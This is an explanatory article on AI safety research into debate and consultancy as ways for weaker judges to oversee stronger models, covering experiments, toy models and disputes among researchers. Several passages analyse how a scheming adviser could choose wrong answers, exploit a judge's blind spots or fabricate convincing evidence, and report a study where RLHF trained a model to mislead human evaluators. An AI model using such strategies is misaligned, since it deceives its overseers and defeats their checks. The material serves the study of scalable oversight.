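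Those results might only show that a model can't learn much from arguing with itself, so the researchers also gave debates between copies of GPT-4 to a weaker judge, Claude 2. On tasks such as MMLU, Claude 2 still did no better with the debates than when it answered directly. On GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong, the debaters seemed to know too little to make a persuasive case for either answer.

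The unassisted judge was much harder to beat here than on the hidden stories, because GPT-4 alone scored above 70% on each of the ten sets. A persuasive wrong argument can also cause such a judge to miss a question it would have got right alone.

After the paper came out, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that its abstract overstated the finding. The abstract said that "debate consistently helps both non-expert models and humans answer questions", without mentioning that the result came from QuALITY. Greenblatt wanted it to name the dataset and say that the debaters had more knowledge than otherwise similar judges. Given the failures elsewhere, Greenblatt thought readers should conclude that the team had found a case where debate works well, rather than that it had picked an interesting task and debate had happened to work.

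Greenblatt also proposed a different test, in which a notably weaker model judges debates about physics questions and the baseline is that same model solving the problems itself. A supervisor can always fall back on that baseline. Greenblatt still considered QuALITY a reasonable choice, and suspected that debate failed on visible problems because models at the time were not smart enough.

Dan Valentine, who had run the human experiments, accepted the criticism and promised to qualify the abstract. Valentine did not regard the failures as strong evidence against debate, since the team had spent only a few weeks on those tasks and had not trained any models. Valentine thought the transcripts mostly added noise when the judge already did well alone, and that the debaters knew too little to help when the judge did badly. Valentine would think less of debate if GPT-5 debated visible problems on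 which it was much better than GPT-4, and a GPT-4 judge still did no better than when answering directly. Kenton and colleagues published a broader test in July 2024, with nine tasks and judges weaker than the debaters.

The abstract in the final version of the paper includes the qualification, limiting the finding to "the QuALITY comprehension task" and adding that the judges lacked information but were otherwise as capable as the debaters. The abstract in the proceedings of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning still has the original, general sentence, and so does the summary on the preprint page, where Khan and colleagues last updated the paper in July 2024. All three versions compare debate only with the unassisted judge, so someone who reads only the abstract sees a gain of 28 points and neither of the other two comparisons.

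## The case for letting the adviser choose its side

Both experiments that had found a benefit from debate used assigned consultancy as a baseline. On 12 March 2024, a month after Khan and colleagues published theirs, Fabien Roger argued for open consultancy in *Open consultancy*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers. He recommended the method even for an adviser that may be scheming, meaning that it hides aims of its own. Roger thought letting such an adviser choose its side would usually extract more correct answers than assigning it one, and would sometimes do better than debate. One adviser is also simpler to run than two, so he wanted researchers to check that their debate protocols improve on open consultancy.

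### Training the adviser, then taking its pick

Roger's proposal includes a way of training the adviser. Each training question has four steps:

1. The adviser picks one of two answers.
2. It writes a justification for that answer.
3. The judge reads both and estimates how likely the answer is to be correct.
4. The adviser receives that estimate as its reward, so training reinforces whatever convinced the judge.

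On a new question, the trained adviser picks a side as if it would have to justify the choice, and the supervisor takes that side as the answer without using the judge. In Roger's version of assigned consultancy, the training is the same except that the side is assigned at random. A random side carries no information about the correct answer, so the judge has to rule on every new question.

Accuracy under this procedure is *p*, the share of questions on which the adviser picks the right side, as it is for a judge who believes everything. But unlike blind trust, this procedure includes oversight during training, which is supposed to stop a deceptive adviser from making *p* arbitrarily low.

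Suppose the judge would give the correct answer a probability of 0.9 after reading the best argument for it, and the wrong answer 0.7 after reading the best argument for that one. An adviser that picks the wrong side earns 0.2 less reward, so training makes that choice rarer whatever the adviser's motives. Roger calls the convincingness of the correct side *c*<sub>c</sub> and that of the incorrect side *c*<sub>i</sub>. An adviser that knows both values and tries to maximize its reward picks the correct answer exactly when *c*<sub>c</sub> > *c*<sub>i</sub>.

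Assigned consultancy needs the same condition and also a well-calibrated judge. A judge who accepts anything above 0.5 would accept both arguments in the example, and so be right half the time. To do better, the judge would have to know that 0.7 is suspiciously low for a correct answer to this question. In open consultancy, the adviser makes that comparison because its reward depends on it.

The judge can also become too trusting. If it learned from an adviser that was nearly always right, it might give every answer full marks, and the adviser could no longer learn from the scores. Roger therefore wants the judge to score each argument as if the adviser's side had been picked at random. To train such a judge, Roger suggests using similar questions with known answers and an adviser that is assigned its sides.

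Some failures would defeat both open consultancy and debate. A scheming adviser might cause a catastrophe with only a few wrong answers, before training could correct it. It might avoid trying good arguments, so training could not reinforce them. Or it might be persuasive enough to argue equally well for either side.

### What the random side costs

A simple calculation shows how much accuracy assigned consultancy can lose. Suppose the correct side is more convincing on a share *p* of questions. Suppose also that on a share *s* of questions, whichever side is stronger, the judge would accept the more convincing argument and reject the other. On the rest, the judge accepts both or rejects both, and is right half of the time. Then

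accuracy with an assigned side = ½ + *s*(*p* − ½),

accuracy with a chosen side = *p*.

If *p* is 80% and *s* is 30%, an adviser that chooses its side picks the right one 80% of the time, while a judge whose adviser was assigned a side is right only 59% of the time. If *p* is 40% and *s* is still 30%, the figures are 40% and 47%. Assigning the side moves accuracy towards 50%, which lowers it when the truth is usually easier to argue and raises it when it isn't.

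The exception matters most for a scheming adviser. If the two sides are equally convincing, it can always argue for the wrong one without being less convincing, while a randomly assigned side would be right half the time. Roger replies that a supervisor who knew this about a question should decide at random and not consult the adviser. But the supervisor may not know which questions these are. For example, a supervisor might separate the two sides perfectly on 80% of questions, while on the other 20% the wrong side is very slightly more convincing and the supervisor would accept either. The adviser's picks are then right 80% of the time, but assigned consultancy scores 90% because it gets half of the hard questions right by luck.

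*Open consultancy* originally claimed that the method was "always" more effective than assigned consultancy. Roger later changed "always" to "usually" and revised the passage on judges who get no signal or a misleading signal from the arguments.

### Three toy models

Roger used three deliberately simplified examples to argue that open consultancy can also beat debate.

In the first, the judge's reactions are noisy. The convincingness of each argument is a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The average is ε for the correct side and −ε for the wrong one, and the draws are independent. In a debate, the judge chooses the side with the higher draw, so

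debate accuracy = Φ(√2 × ε/σ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A neutral judge who hears one assigned adviser accepts any draw above zero and is right with probability Φ(ε/σ). An adviser that chooses its own side can't predict the draws, so its best choice is always the correct answer.

| Advantage of the truth (ε/σ) | Assigned consultancy | Debate | Open consultancy (adviser's pick) |
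|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 76% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 84% | 92% | 100% |

Roger was thinking of small advantages like the one in the first row. In that case, an adviser would need about 200 judged arguments for each side before the benefit of telling the truth stood out from the noise by two standard errors. Once the adviser had learned that telling the truth was better, the noise would no longer matter, whereas the result of every debate depends on a fresh draw of that noise.

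The second row resembles the results of Khan and colleagues, whose model judge scored 76% with debate and 54% with assigned consultancy. The toy model gives 69% for consultancy with a neutral judge, but 57% if the judge accepts 90% of arguments, roughly as GPT-4-Turbo did with the strongest consultants. A noisy judge that accepts most arguments could therefore account for most of consultancy's poor score, as Roger suspected.

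The close match doesn't support the 100% in the last column, which depends on the adviser being unable to predict the noise. If a scheming adviser could predict all the noise, it would pick the wrong side whenever that side was going to look better, and open consultancy would be exactly as accurate as debate. Predicting even some of the noise lowers accuracy sharply when the advantage is small. Predicting a tenth of it (measured as variance) lowers accuracy from 100% to 67% in the first row, but only to 99% in the second.

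In the second toy model, the judge reads only Spanish, but the adviser doesn't know this and quotes from a large collection of texts. A Spanish quotation supporting the correct answer makes the judge certain, and any other quotation leaves the judge at 50%. Suppose 4% of questions have a Spanish source. Debate is right on all of those and half of the rest, or 52% overall. An adviser that doesn't know why the judge is sometimes convinced should always argue for the correct answer, because that earns 0.52 on average and arguing for the wrong one earns at most 0.50.

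This works only while the adviser doesn't know that the judge reads only Spanish. If it found out, it would know that its choice made no difference to its reward on 96% of questions, and a scheming adviser could get all of them wrong. Long training against the same judge would give it many chances to find out.

The third example is a mathematical statement that the adviser can check only by a long calculation whose result is hard to predict. An adviser with an assigned side takes a risk if it calculates in front of the judge, because half the time the result will support the other answer. If the adviser is free to choose, it can calculate first and then pick a side, and the judge may take the visible calculation as a sign of good faith.

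Roger expected this advantage to be largest when the model cannot reason privately, but newer models often can. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), for example, the models reason privately before they write anything for the judge. An adviser with an assigned side could then do the calculation without revealing an unwelcome result. But it would still have to defend the wrong answer half of the time, and the judge would never see the working.

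### Comparing like with like

Julian Michael, the lead author of the New York University study, replied to the post under the username julianjm. Michael agreed that open consultancy was a good idea for a baseline, but did not think its advantages required a single adviser. In Michael's view, a model trained through debate would also learn which answers win, so it would choose the answer it expected to be most convincing and defend it against the next most likely one. Michael thought researchers should compare open consultancy with this "open" form of debate.

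The first toy model shows why that matters. A model trained on the results of noisy debates would also learn that the correct side wins more often, and would always pick it. The next table extends the calculation to all combinations, with the truth's advantage set at half a standard deviation. The agreeable judge accepts 90% of assigned advisers' arguments.

| Protocol | Verdict of a neutral judge | Verdict of an agreeable judge | Adviser's pick after training |
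|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | 69% | 57% | 50% (random side) |
| Open consultancy | 69% | 97% | 100% |
| Debate | 76% | 76% | 100% |

Roger compares a trained adviser's pick, which scores 100%, with the judge's verdict on a single debate, which scores 76%. The protocols differ in the number of advisers and the source of the final answer, but only the source matters in this model. If the adviser's pick counts as the answer in both protocols, they tie. Roger replied that the post had not considered debate as a training signal and agreed that using it that way would bring the same benefits. The post had suggested something similar called "distilled debate", in which an expert predicts how a debate would end and the supervisor takes the prediction as the answer.

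The accuracy of the judge's verdicts measures the quality of the feedback an adviser would receive in training. To measure what a supervisor gets after that training, we can use the accuracy of the adviser's picks, but only if the judge's feedback has shaped the adviser. If the adviser has never trained against the judge, its picks reflect only the knowledge and honesty it already had. Google DeepMind's first measurements of open consultancy, on nine tasks in 2024, used untrained advisers and scored the judge's verdicts. Elasky and colleagues did the same in 2026, when they made open consultancy their main baseline, so neither experiment tests Roger's claim about training.

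Michael also defended the even split between right and wrong advisers as a way to compare methods of supervision, not to answer real questions. When the adviser is usually right, supervision can contribute less. A question with two equally likely answers has one bit of uncertainty, but at odds of 90 to 10 it has only 0.47 bits, so differences between methods are harder to detect. Michael added that a supervisor of a fairly reliable model might concentrate on the cases where the model goes wrong, which would bring the odds back towards even.

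Roger accepted assigned consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for papers about how to make debate work. For papers about how to get answers from an untrusted expert, Roger wanted a comparison with the best alternative to debate that is robust to scheming. The 10-point gain in the human debates is evidence about how to make debate work, but a supervisor deciding whether to use debate at all would need the comparison with the best alternative.

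### When a lie is as convincing as the truth

Akbir Khan, who had given Roger feedback on a draft, objected to the assumption that the correct side is easier to argue. In a debate, the judge has to choose, so the two sides' chances of winning add up to 1. With a single adviser, no such constraint applies to *c*<sub>c</sub> and *c*<sub>i</sub>, and the judge may find both arguments excellent. Khan saw no reason to expect *c*<sub>c</sub> to be higher than *c*<sub>i</sub> when there is no opponent, because the judge isn't an expert and can't easily tell truth from lies.

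Khan's example was the square root of 3, which is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. Khan could write plausible arguments both for and against this, and a judge who saw only one of them might accept it. Someone arguing the false side could give the root as 1.7320508 and write that as the fraction 17,320,508/10,000,000. In a debate, the opponent could tell the judge to square that number on a calculator, which gives slightly less than 3 and shows that the number is only an approximation. An adviser arguing alone for the false answer has no reason to mention this check.

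If the false argument is simpler and more appealing than the real proof, training will reward the adviser for giving the wrong answer. Khan said that assigned consultancy "certainly trumps" open consultancy in such cases, because a scheming adviser would take every opportunity to mislead. The earlier calculation gives the same ranking, but when *p* is below 50% assigned consultancy also does worse than a coin toss. The objection matters more for the comparison with debate. An opponent's reply might make the truth more convincing on the questions where a lone adviser could get away with a lie, and Roger's first toy model rules this out by assuming that presenting two arguments side by side has no effect. A reply may not help, though, since the human judges in the 2022 experiments did no better after reading rebuttals.

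Khan thought open consultancy was a better baseline for AI control, a field that studies how to use models safely even if they are scheming. In control, the model may be dishonest and people have time to check only some of its work. In scalable oversight, the judge also lacks expertise, and more checking time may not help. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better with very capable AIs, largely because arguments need answers, but thought it was an open empirical question when and for which tasks this starts to matter. Roger also conceded that the post may have overstated open consultancy's advantage over assigned consultancy.

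### The predictions so far

Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY. Roger assumed reinforcement learning without techniques that would help the adviser learn the judge's habits from less data. For GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Roger gave a 50% probability to a version of this prediction in which the adviser reasons before picking a side and the judge is less capable or has fewer resources.

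Khan and colleagues gave some support to the first prediction when they found that even highly persuasive consultants convinced the judge more often when defending the correct answer. The gap had narrowed in percentage points, but Roger expected it to widen in log odds, a scale that gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. For example, if acceptance rates rise from 80% to 98% for correct answers and from 60% to 90% for incorrect ones, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 8. But the odds of acceptance rise from 4 to 1 to 49 to 1 for correct answers, and from 1.5 to 1 to 9 to 1 for incorrect ones, so the ratio between them roughly doubles.

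Average acceptance rates still don't show which side an adviser would choose on a particular question. In the earlier example, the judge believes 94% of correct advisers and 86% of wrong ones. If its verdicts are consistent, it would accept either side on at least 80% of questions. On those questions, an adviser rewarded only for whether the judge accepts its answer would have no reason to prefer the correct side, so Roger's prediction depends on smaller differences in the judge's confidence.

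Nobody appears to have run either test. Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants on QuALITY but assigned their sides. The closest experiment is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, including Khan (2024). A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argued for its choice. In one version, its reward came from a second model that imitated the human verdicts Khan and colleagues had collected. Human evaluators then had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was correct.

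After training, the judges approved the adviser's answers 6 percentage points more often, but its picks were hardly more accurate. On questions that the adviser got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers the judges accepted rose from 41% to 65%. Their overall accuracy fell from 57% to 42%. Training therefore made oversight much worse when measured by the judge's verdict, even though it had almost no benefit when measured by the adviser's pick.

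This counts against Roger's prediction, especially since the model's picks improved when Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, but not when they rewarded it for being convincing. However, the experiment differed considerably from the test Roger had in mind. It had no debate or assigned consultancy to compare with, and a stronger adviser might have known the right answer more often. The model also learned to make up evidence convincingly, which would have been harder with the automatic quotation checks that Khan and colleagues used.

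An adviser may also choose its side by guessing what the judge wants to hear. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models to choose sides on 145 questions of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas. The models often switched to the judge's side when told that the judge was likely to disagree with them, but rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often as lone consultants than as debaters.

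The judge had in fact been told to stay neutral, and the models persuaded it more often when they argued for what they had initially believed. Switching sides was therefore usually a mistake, and a reward from this judge would have discouraged it. A judge who really held the opposing views might have rewarded switching.

The 2026 experiments by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues provide the best evidence that training can make an uncooperative adviser tell the truth, though they used mathematics problems. A single adviser wrote a solution and was rewarded according to the share of a weaker judge's votes it won. In one test, the researchers instructed the adviser to give wrong final answers. Its accuracy was much lower at first, but with training it peaked at about the same level as that of an adviser with ordinary instructions, because solving the problem was an easier way to win the judge's approval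 than arguing for a wrong answer. The researchers call this a relatively mild test, since the adviser was following an instruction and had not learned to deceive. With further training, the single adviser began to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its accuracy fell. Its accuracy held up when a critic was trained alongside it, an arrangement close to the open debate that Michael had asked for.

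## Google DeepMind's nine tasks: direct questioning, open consultancy and a corrected error

Critics of the early debate experiments had asked for debates in which a weaker judge could see the whole problem, and for a comparison with open consultancy, in which the adviser picks its own side. In July 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published both. They tested debate on nine tasks, including six where the judge could see all the information. Debate beat assigned consultancy on all three types of task, but it clearly beat a judge working alone only on the tasks with hidden texts. The team corrected an error in its analysis, and in the corrected results debate was often less accurate than open consultancy.

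The models are long out of date, so the results are a poor guide to what current judges can do. They are still useful for comparing baselines, because the same judges answered the same questions under each one.

### The same questions with and without help

Three of the tasks had hidden texts: the QuALITY stories that Khan and colleagues had used, BoolQ's yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and GPQA science questions with an expert's explanation. Five tasks were closed: GPQA without the explanations, MMLU's exam questions, TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, PrOntoQA's artificial logic puzzles, and school mathematics problems in which the judge had to pick the program that computes the right answer. The ninth task, MMMU, had college-level questions with images. The team drew 128 questions from each task.

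Gemini Pro 1.5 played the consultant and both debaters. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could read images, so on MMMU the judge was always as capable as the debaters.

Two of the six protocols, the unassisted judge and the judge with the source, involved no adviser. On tasks with a hidden text, the difference between their scores measures how much reading the text helps a particular judge, and so how much a protocol could gain by passing on the right passages.

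How well a judge does alone depends on the questions and on the wrong answers offered. Kenton and colleagues noted that the BoolQ articles might be unnecessary because facts from Wikipedia may already be familiar to a language model. For most multiple-choice questions, they paired the correct answer with a wrong one picked at random, whereas Khan and colleagues had used the most tempting one. A random wrong answer is often easy to rule out, which raises the unassisted score and leaves debate less room to improve on it.

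Debates lasted three rounds, with the debaters writing simultaneously, and at each turn Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the most persuasive of four drafts. Debaters and consultants had the same limit of 150 words a turn, so a judge in a debate could read twice as much argument as one in a consultancy. Khan and colleagues had equalised the total length. The extra text probably didn't matter much, since cutting either protocol from three rounds to one made no significant difference to accuracy.

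### Debate against each baseline

Debate was more accurate than assigned consultancy on both hidden texts and closed tasks. Earlier work had shown this only for QuALITY. On the image questions, judges with a consultant were less accurate than judges with no adviser at all, so debate could beat consultancy there without being any help. (The main text calls consultancy's shortfall on these questions significant, but the appendix reports no clear difference between consultancy and debate.)

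Against the unassisted judge, the results varied with the judge and the type of task.

| Judge | Debate compared with the unassisted judge: hidden texts | Debate compared with the unassisted judge: closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

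On the image questions, the difference between debate and direct answering was not significant either (*p* = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as the most informative judges, and conclude that debate brought little or no benefit on closed tasks. They discount Gemini Pro 1.5 because it was judging copies of itself, so the judge was as able as the debaters. They discount Gemma 7B because it was probably too weak to learn anything from the arguments. Excluding Gemma 7B is harder to accept than excluding Gemini Pro 1.5, because debate is supposed to help judges who are much weaker than the debaters, and it failed with the weakest judge tested. After both exclusions, only one judge has a significant gain, and it is just inside the usual threshold, which is weak evidence when the team tested four judges.

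The experiment could also have missed a small benefit. At an accuracy of 75%, a sample of 128 questions has a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way. Pooling the five closed tasks reduces that to about 3.4 points.

On the tasks with hidden texts, judges were most accurate when given the source, whichever model was judging. Even Gemma 7B did better from reading an article than from reading Gemini Pro 1.5's arguments about it. These articles were short enough for a weak model to read, so a supervisor would have no reason to use debate on them. The comparison still shows how much accuracy judges lose when they know a text only through advocates.

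### A weak baseline and an unpractised judge

Kenton and colleagues gave little weight to debate's win over assigned consultancy, which they called "a weak baseline to beat". They would have seen a significant advantage over the unassisted judge, or even parity with a judge who had the source, as strong evidence for debate. They reported seeing neither result.

The team remained optimistic for two reasons. First, researchers mainly want to use debate for training, and this experiment involved no training. Second, tuning gave the baseline an advantage. Developers tune language models to answer questions directly, as the unassisted judge did, because most benchmarks and users ask for that. The models have had much less practice at judging debates. The team suggested training judges on debates or using human judges.

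The team read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, and their findings give this explanation some support. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge didn't take this into account. The other 12 debates, about common misconceptions, went wrong for more varied reasons. In six of them, the question was ambiguous, and the debater with the wrong answer won by interpreting the question in its own favor.

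The team tried two changes to the judges' prompts that might have helped if judges were ignoring good arguments. Showing judges six worked examples made no consistent difference, and letting them reason step by step before giving a verdict either had no clear effect or made them less accurate. The team suspects that a weak judge that works through the problem attends less to the better reasoning in the transcript.

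More persuasive debaters didn't help much either. Choosing the best of four drafts barely changed judge accuracy. When the team compared debaters built from four models, stronger ones led to more accurate verdicts on tasks where the judge couldn't see the text, but made less difference on closed tasks. Debaters' skill probably matters more when the judge depends on them for information. Khan and colleagues found that the advantage of defending the correct answer grew as debaters became more persuasive, but the team found no clear trend.

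### Letting one side choose

Kenton and colleagues introduced open debate for comparison with open consultancy. One debater, the protagonist, defends the answer it would have given if asked directly, and the other has to argue against that answer.

The team ran no new conversations for either open protocol. It had already run every consultancy twice, once for each answer. For open consultancy, it kept only the transcripts in which the consultant defended the answer it had given to a direct question. For open debate, it labelled one debater as the protagonist. Every debate already had an advocate on each side, so judge accuracy in open debate was almost identical to that in ordinary debate. The label only lets us measure judge accuracy separately for debates where the protagonist was right and debates where it was wrong.

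Filtering saved a lot of computation, but it left out some of what makes open consultancy different. The consultant was told to argue for an assigned answer, so it could not choose a side by working out which was easier to defend. The judge knew only that the assigned answer might be correct or incorrect. A judge who knew that the consultant had chosen its own side, and usually chose well, would have had good reason to trust it more. The results are therefore those of assigned consultancy, reweighted by how often Gemini Pro 1.5 was right.

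Judges were slightly more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate when the adviser had chosen correctly, but much less accurate when it had chosen wrongly. In their summary of the results, Kenton and colleagues write that judges in open consultancy were equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong.

If so, the judge's approval carries no information, because the answers it accepts are wrong exactly as often as the adviser's answers overall. Such a judge loses accuracy by rejecting answers, as long as the adviser is right more than half of the time.

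The next table shows what this means for a supervisor. The first column of percentages is from the experiment, and the rest are calculated from invented acceptance rates. These rates assume that the judge in open consultancy accepts 90% of the adviser's answers, right or wrong, and that the judge in open debate accepts 80% of the protagonist's correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones.

| Task type | Adviser's choice is correct | Judge accuracy: open consultancy | Judge accuracy: open debate | Errors among accepted answers: open consultancy | Errors among accepted answers: open debate |
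|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 88% | 80% | 76% | 12% | 8% |
| Closed | 84% | 77% | 75% | 16% | 11% |
| Images | 71% | 67% | 71% | 29% | 20% |

In this example, open consultancy is more accurate than open debate whenever the adviser is right more than 80% of the time. The judge rarely overrules a correct adviser, and correct advice is common enough to outweigh the mistakes the judge accepts. But open debate always leaves a smaller share of mistakes among the accepted answers. If developers rewarded a model for the answers its judge accepted, mistakes under open consultancy would make up the same share of the rewarded answers as of all the model's answers. Open debate would lower that share but would also reject more correct answers.

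Kenton and colleagues consider catching the stronger model's mistakes perhaps the most important ability for a judge during training, and open debate did better on that measure. Roger was not surprised that open consultancy did badly when the consultant was mistaken, having seen it as a way to find out what a model believes and never expected it to catch errors in those beliefs.

### The error in the first version

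The first published results made open consultancy look worse than it was. The team posted a summary on the AI Alignment Forum on 8 July 2024, and Roger replied that the open results were hard to interpret because their chart didn't show the judge's accuracy when answering directly. A comparison with an earlier chart suggested that weak judges would have been more accurate if they had just trusted the consultant.

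That prompted the team to check its code, which had selected the wrong transcripts. The code had used the weak judge's answer, instead of the consultant's, to decide which side the consultant would have chosen. By 11 July, the team had replaced the charts in the post, and the main change was higher accuracy for open consultancy. With weak judges, its accuracy rose to roughly the level that Gemini Pro 1.5 reached by answering directly, and was now higher than that of open debate.

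The size of the mistake is easy to work out if we assume the judge would accept the same share of right and wrong advice in both sets of transcripts. Let *p* and *q* be how often the adviser's and the judge's own answers are correct, and let *r* and *f* be, as before, the judge's rates of accepting correct and wrong advice. Using the judge's answers instead of the adviser's lowers open consultancy by

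(*p* − *q*)(*r* + *f* − 1).

For the closed tasks in the table, *p* is 84% and the judge accepts 90% of all advice. Assuming the judge alone would be right 65% of the time, open consultancy scores 62% with the error, so open debate, at 75%, appears 13 points better. With the correct transcripts, open consultancy scores 77%, which is 2 points higher than open debate.

The error had no effect on debate's accuracy, because changing which debater counts as the protagonist doesn't change the judge's verdict. It also made no difference when Gemini Pro 1.5 was the judge, since judge and adviser were then the same model. It probably had a smaller effect on tasks with hidden texts than on closed tasks, because the procedure for hidden texts used answers given after reading the article, and even weak judges did fairly well when they could read it.

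On closed tasks, the faulty selection meant that the adviser always defended the answer the judge would have given alone. The supposed gain over open consultancy was therefore closer to a gain over a judge with no help.

The preprint's text described open debate and open consultancy as about equally accurate on closed and image tasks. In the version published in the NeurIPS proceedings, Kenton and colleagues limit this claim to their strongest judge and add that weaker judges were less accurate in open debate than in open consultancy. The correction did not change the finding that judges are better at catching a mistaken adviser in a debate. That is the only finding about the open protocols in the published abstract, which doesn't mention the weaker judges' lower accuracy in open debate.

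The correction does not settle whether debate is worse than open consultancy when both debaters can choose which answer to argue for. In Kenton and colleagues' version of open debate, the opponent had to attack the protagonist's answer even when it was correct. They wanted to test a version in which both debaters could choose, and could even agree. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues used a design closer to this, with a critic that may endorse the answer under review. They cite the nine-task experiment as a case of weak or null effects when judges can see the whole problem.

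### Training the judge and its baseline

Julian Michael, reviewing the field in the 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, called the lack of positive results on DeepMind's closed tasks "a little bit disappointing". Michael also mentioned very preliminary results from Charlie George of Elicit, a company that makes AI tools for research. In *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, George and colleagues (2024) had tried the DeepMind team's suggested remedy of training the judge.

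The researchers used MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions with ten options each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible of the nine wrong answers. One debater defended that answer and the other defended the correct one. The researchers trained judges on 500 finished debates, together with the correct answers, and tested them on 1,000 other questions. The judges decided each test question twice, with the order of the debaters swapped.

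The baseline was a "blind" judge, which had trained on the same 500 questions and answers but never saw a debate. This is a fairer baseline than an untrained judge, because training on exam questions can make a model better at answering them directly. Using an untrained judge would make any such improvement look like an effect of debate.

Both weaker judges improved on the blind baseline when GPT-4o played the debaters. The last column of the table compares the same scores with a blind GPT-4o, which was right 79.8% of the time after the same training.

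| Judge | GPT-4o's arguments | Blind judge | Judge with debate | Gain over the blind judge | Gain over a blind GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Single draft | 69.2% | 73.15% | +3.95 points | −6.65 points |
| GPT-3.5 | Best of four drafts | 69.2% | 75.2% | +6 points | −4.6 points |
| GPT-4o mini | Single draft | 73.0% | 79.25% | +6.25 points | −0.55 points |
| GPT-4o mini | Best of four drafts | 73.0% | 79.75% | +6.75 points | −0.05 points |

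George and colleagues put the benefit at five to six points, which is statistically significant but, as they acknowledge, rather small. It is still more than the DeepMind team had found on visible problems. Debate did not help untrained judges here either. Without training, GPT-3.5 never did better than the blind judge, whichever debaters were used. This fits the suggestion that judges in the DeepMind experiment lacked practice.

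A supervisor could also have asked GPT-4o for the answer and accepted it. Compared with that baseline, debate scored 4.6 points lower with GPT-3.5 as the judge, even with the best arguments, and equally well with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Equalling the baseline is a good result for a weak judge, because its accuracy did not depend on assuming that GPT-4o was honest. The blind GPT-4o was a slightly later release than the one that debated, and it had probably answered without reasoning first, so accepting GPT-4o's answers might have given even higher accuracy.

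When the debaters were copies of the judge's own model, GPT-4o mini gained 4.65 points over its blind baseline, GPT-3.5 gained only about half a point, and GPT-4o's gain of 3 points was not significant. GPT-3.5 did better with GPT-4o's arguments than with its own, so the benefit depended on the debaters' knowledge or skill and not only on practice at judging.

The results also depended on which debates the judges were trained on. Judges trained on debaters ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o did not improve on the blind baseline. George and colleagues suspect that these judges learned to ignore the debates because their quality was so uneven. A judge trained only on GPT-4o's debates was more accurate when the debaters were more skilled. But a commenter pointed out that weaker debaters were also less like the ones this judge had learned from, which could produce the same pattern.

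The experiment had no consultancy condition of any kind. GPT-4o's arguments might have helped the trained judges just as much if a single adviser had written them, or if the two sides had never replied to each other.

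## Showing the judge both sides without a debate

The exam-question experiment by George and colleagues could not show whether judges had gained from hearing a case for each answer, from comparing the two cases or from the debaters' replies. In September 2024, Arnesen and colleagues separated these effects by adding two stronger forms of consultancy to a test on the hidden QuALITY stories. Their judge was right 68% of the time after hearing one assigned adviser, 75% after reading two cases written without sight of each other, and 77% after debates.

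### Three forms of consultancy

The debaters and consultants were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and could read the story. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, saw only their speeches, with genuine quotations from the story marked. Each side gave two speeches. The debaters wrote theirs simultaneously, so each could answer the other only in its second speech.

**Single consultancy** is the usual assigned consultancy, here without questions from the judge.

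In **ensembled consultancy**, the judge reads a consultant's case for answer A and says how confident it is in A. It then reads a separate case for answer B, with no memory of the other one, and says how confident it is in B. If these confidences are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, averaging the two judgements gives

probability of A = ½(*c*<sub>A</sub> + 1 − *c*<sub>B</sub>),

which is above one half exactly when *c*<sub>A</sub> is larger than *c*<sub>B</sub>. Suppose a suspicious judge gives the correct answer 0.45 and the wrong answer 0.30. In single consultancy it rejects both and is right half of the time, but the average picks the correct answer. Averaging cancels out any general tendency to trust or distrust advisers.

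Roger wanted the adviser in open consultancy to make the same comparison. An adviser that could predict this judge's confidence exactly, and always argued for the side the judge would find more convincing, would choose the right side 72% of the time, the same rate as ensembled consultancy.

In **double consultancy**, the judge reads both cases together and gives one verdict.

All three forms used the same consultants, which the team had trained to convince the judge in single consultancy. The debaters had trained against an opponent. Debate therefore differs from double consultancy in how the advocates were trained, as well as in letting them reply to each other.

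### Making the judge neutral

The untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, which made single consultancy too easy to beat. The judge used by Khan and colleagues had agreed even more often, and Michael called it "way too exploitable" in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Arnesen and colleagues wanted a harder baseline, with a judge that started from even odds.

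The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, retrained on 851 debates and 760 consultancies from the two earlier experiments on these stories. It learned to imitate the human judges' verdicts and confidence, including the roughly one verdict in ten that was wrong. Its instructions said that half of the consultants were defending wrong answers, and that it should consider whether a consultant with the right answer would have had a stronger case. The judge accepted only 36% of the arguments from the first consultants and about half of those from the fully trained ones.

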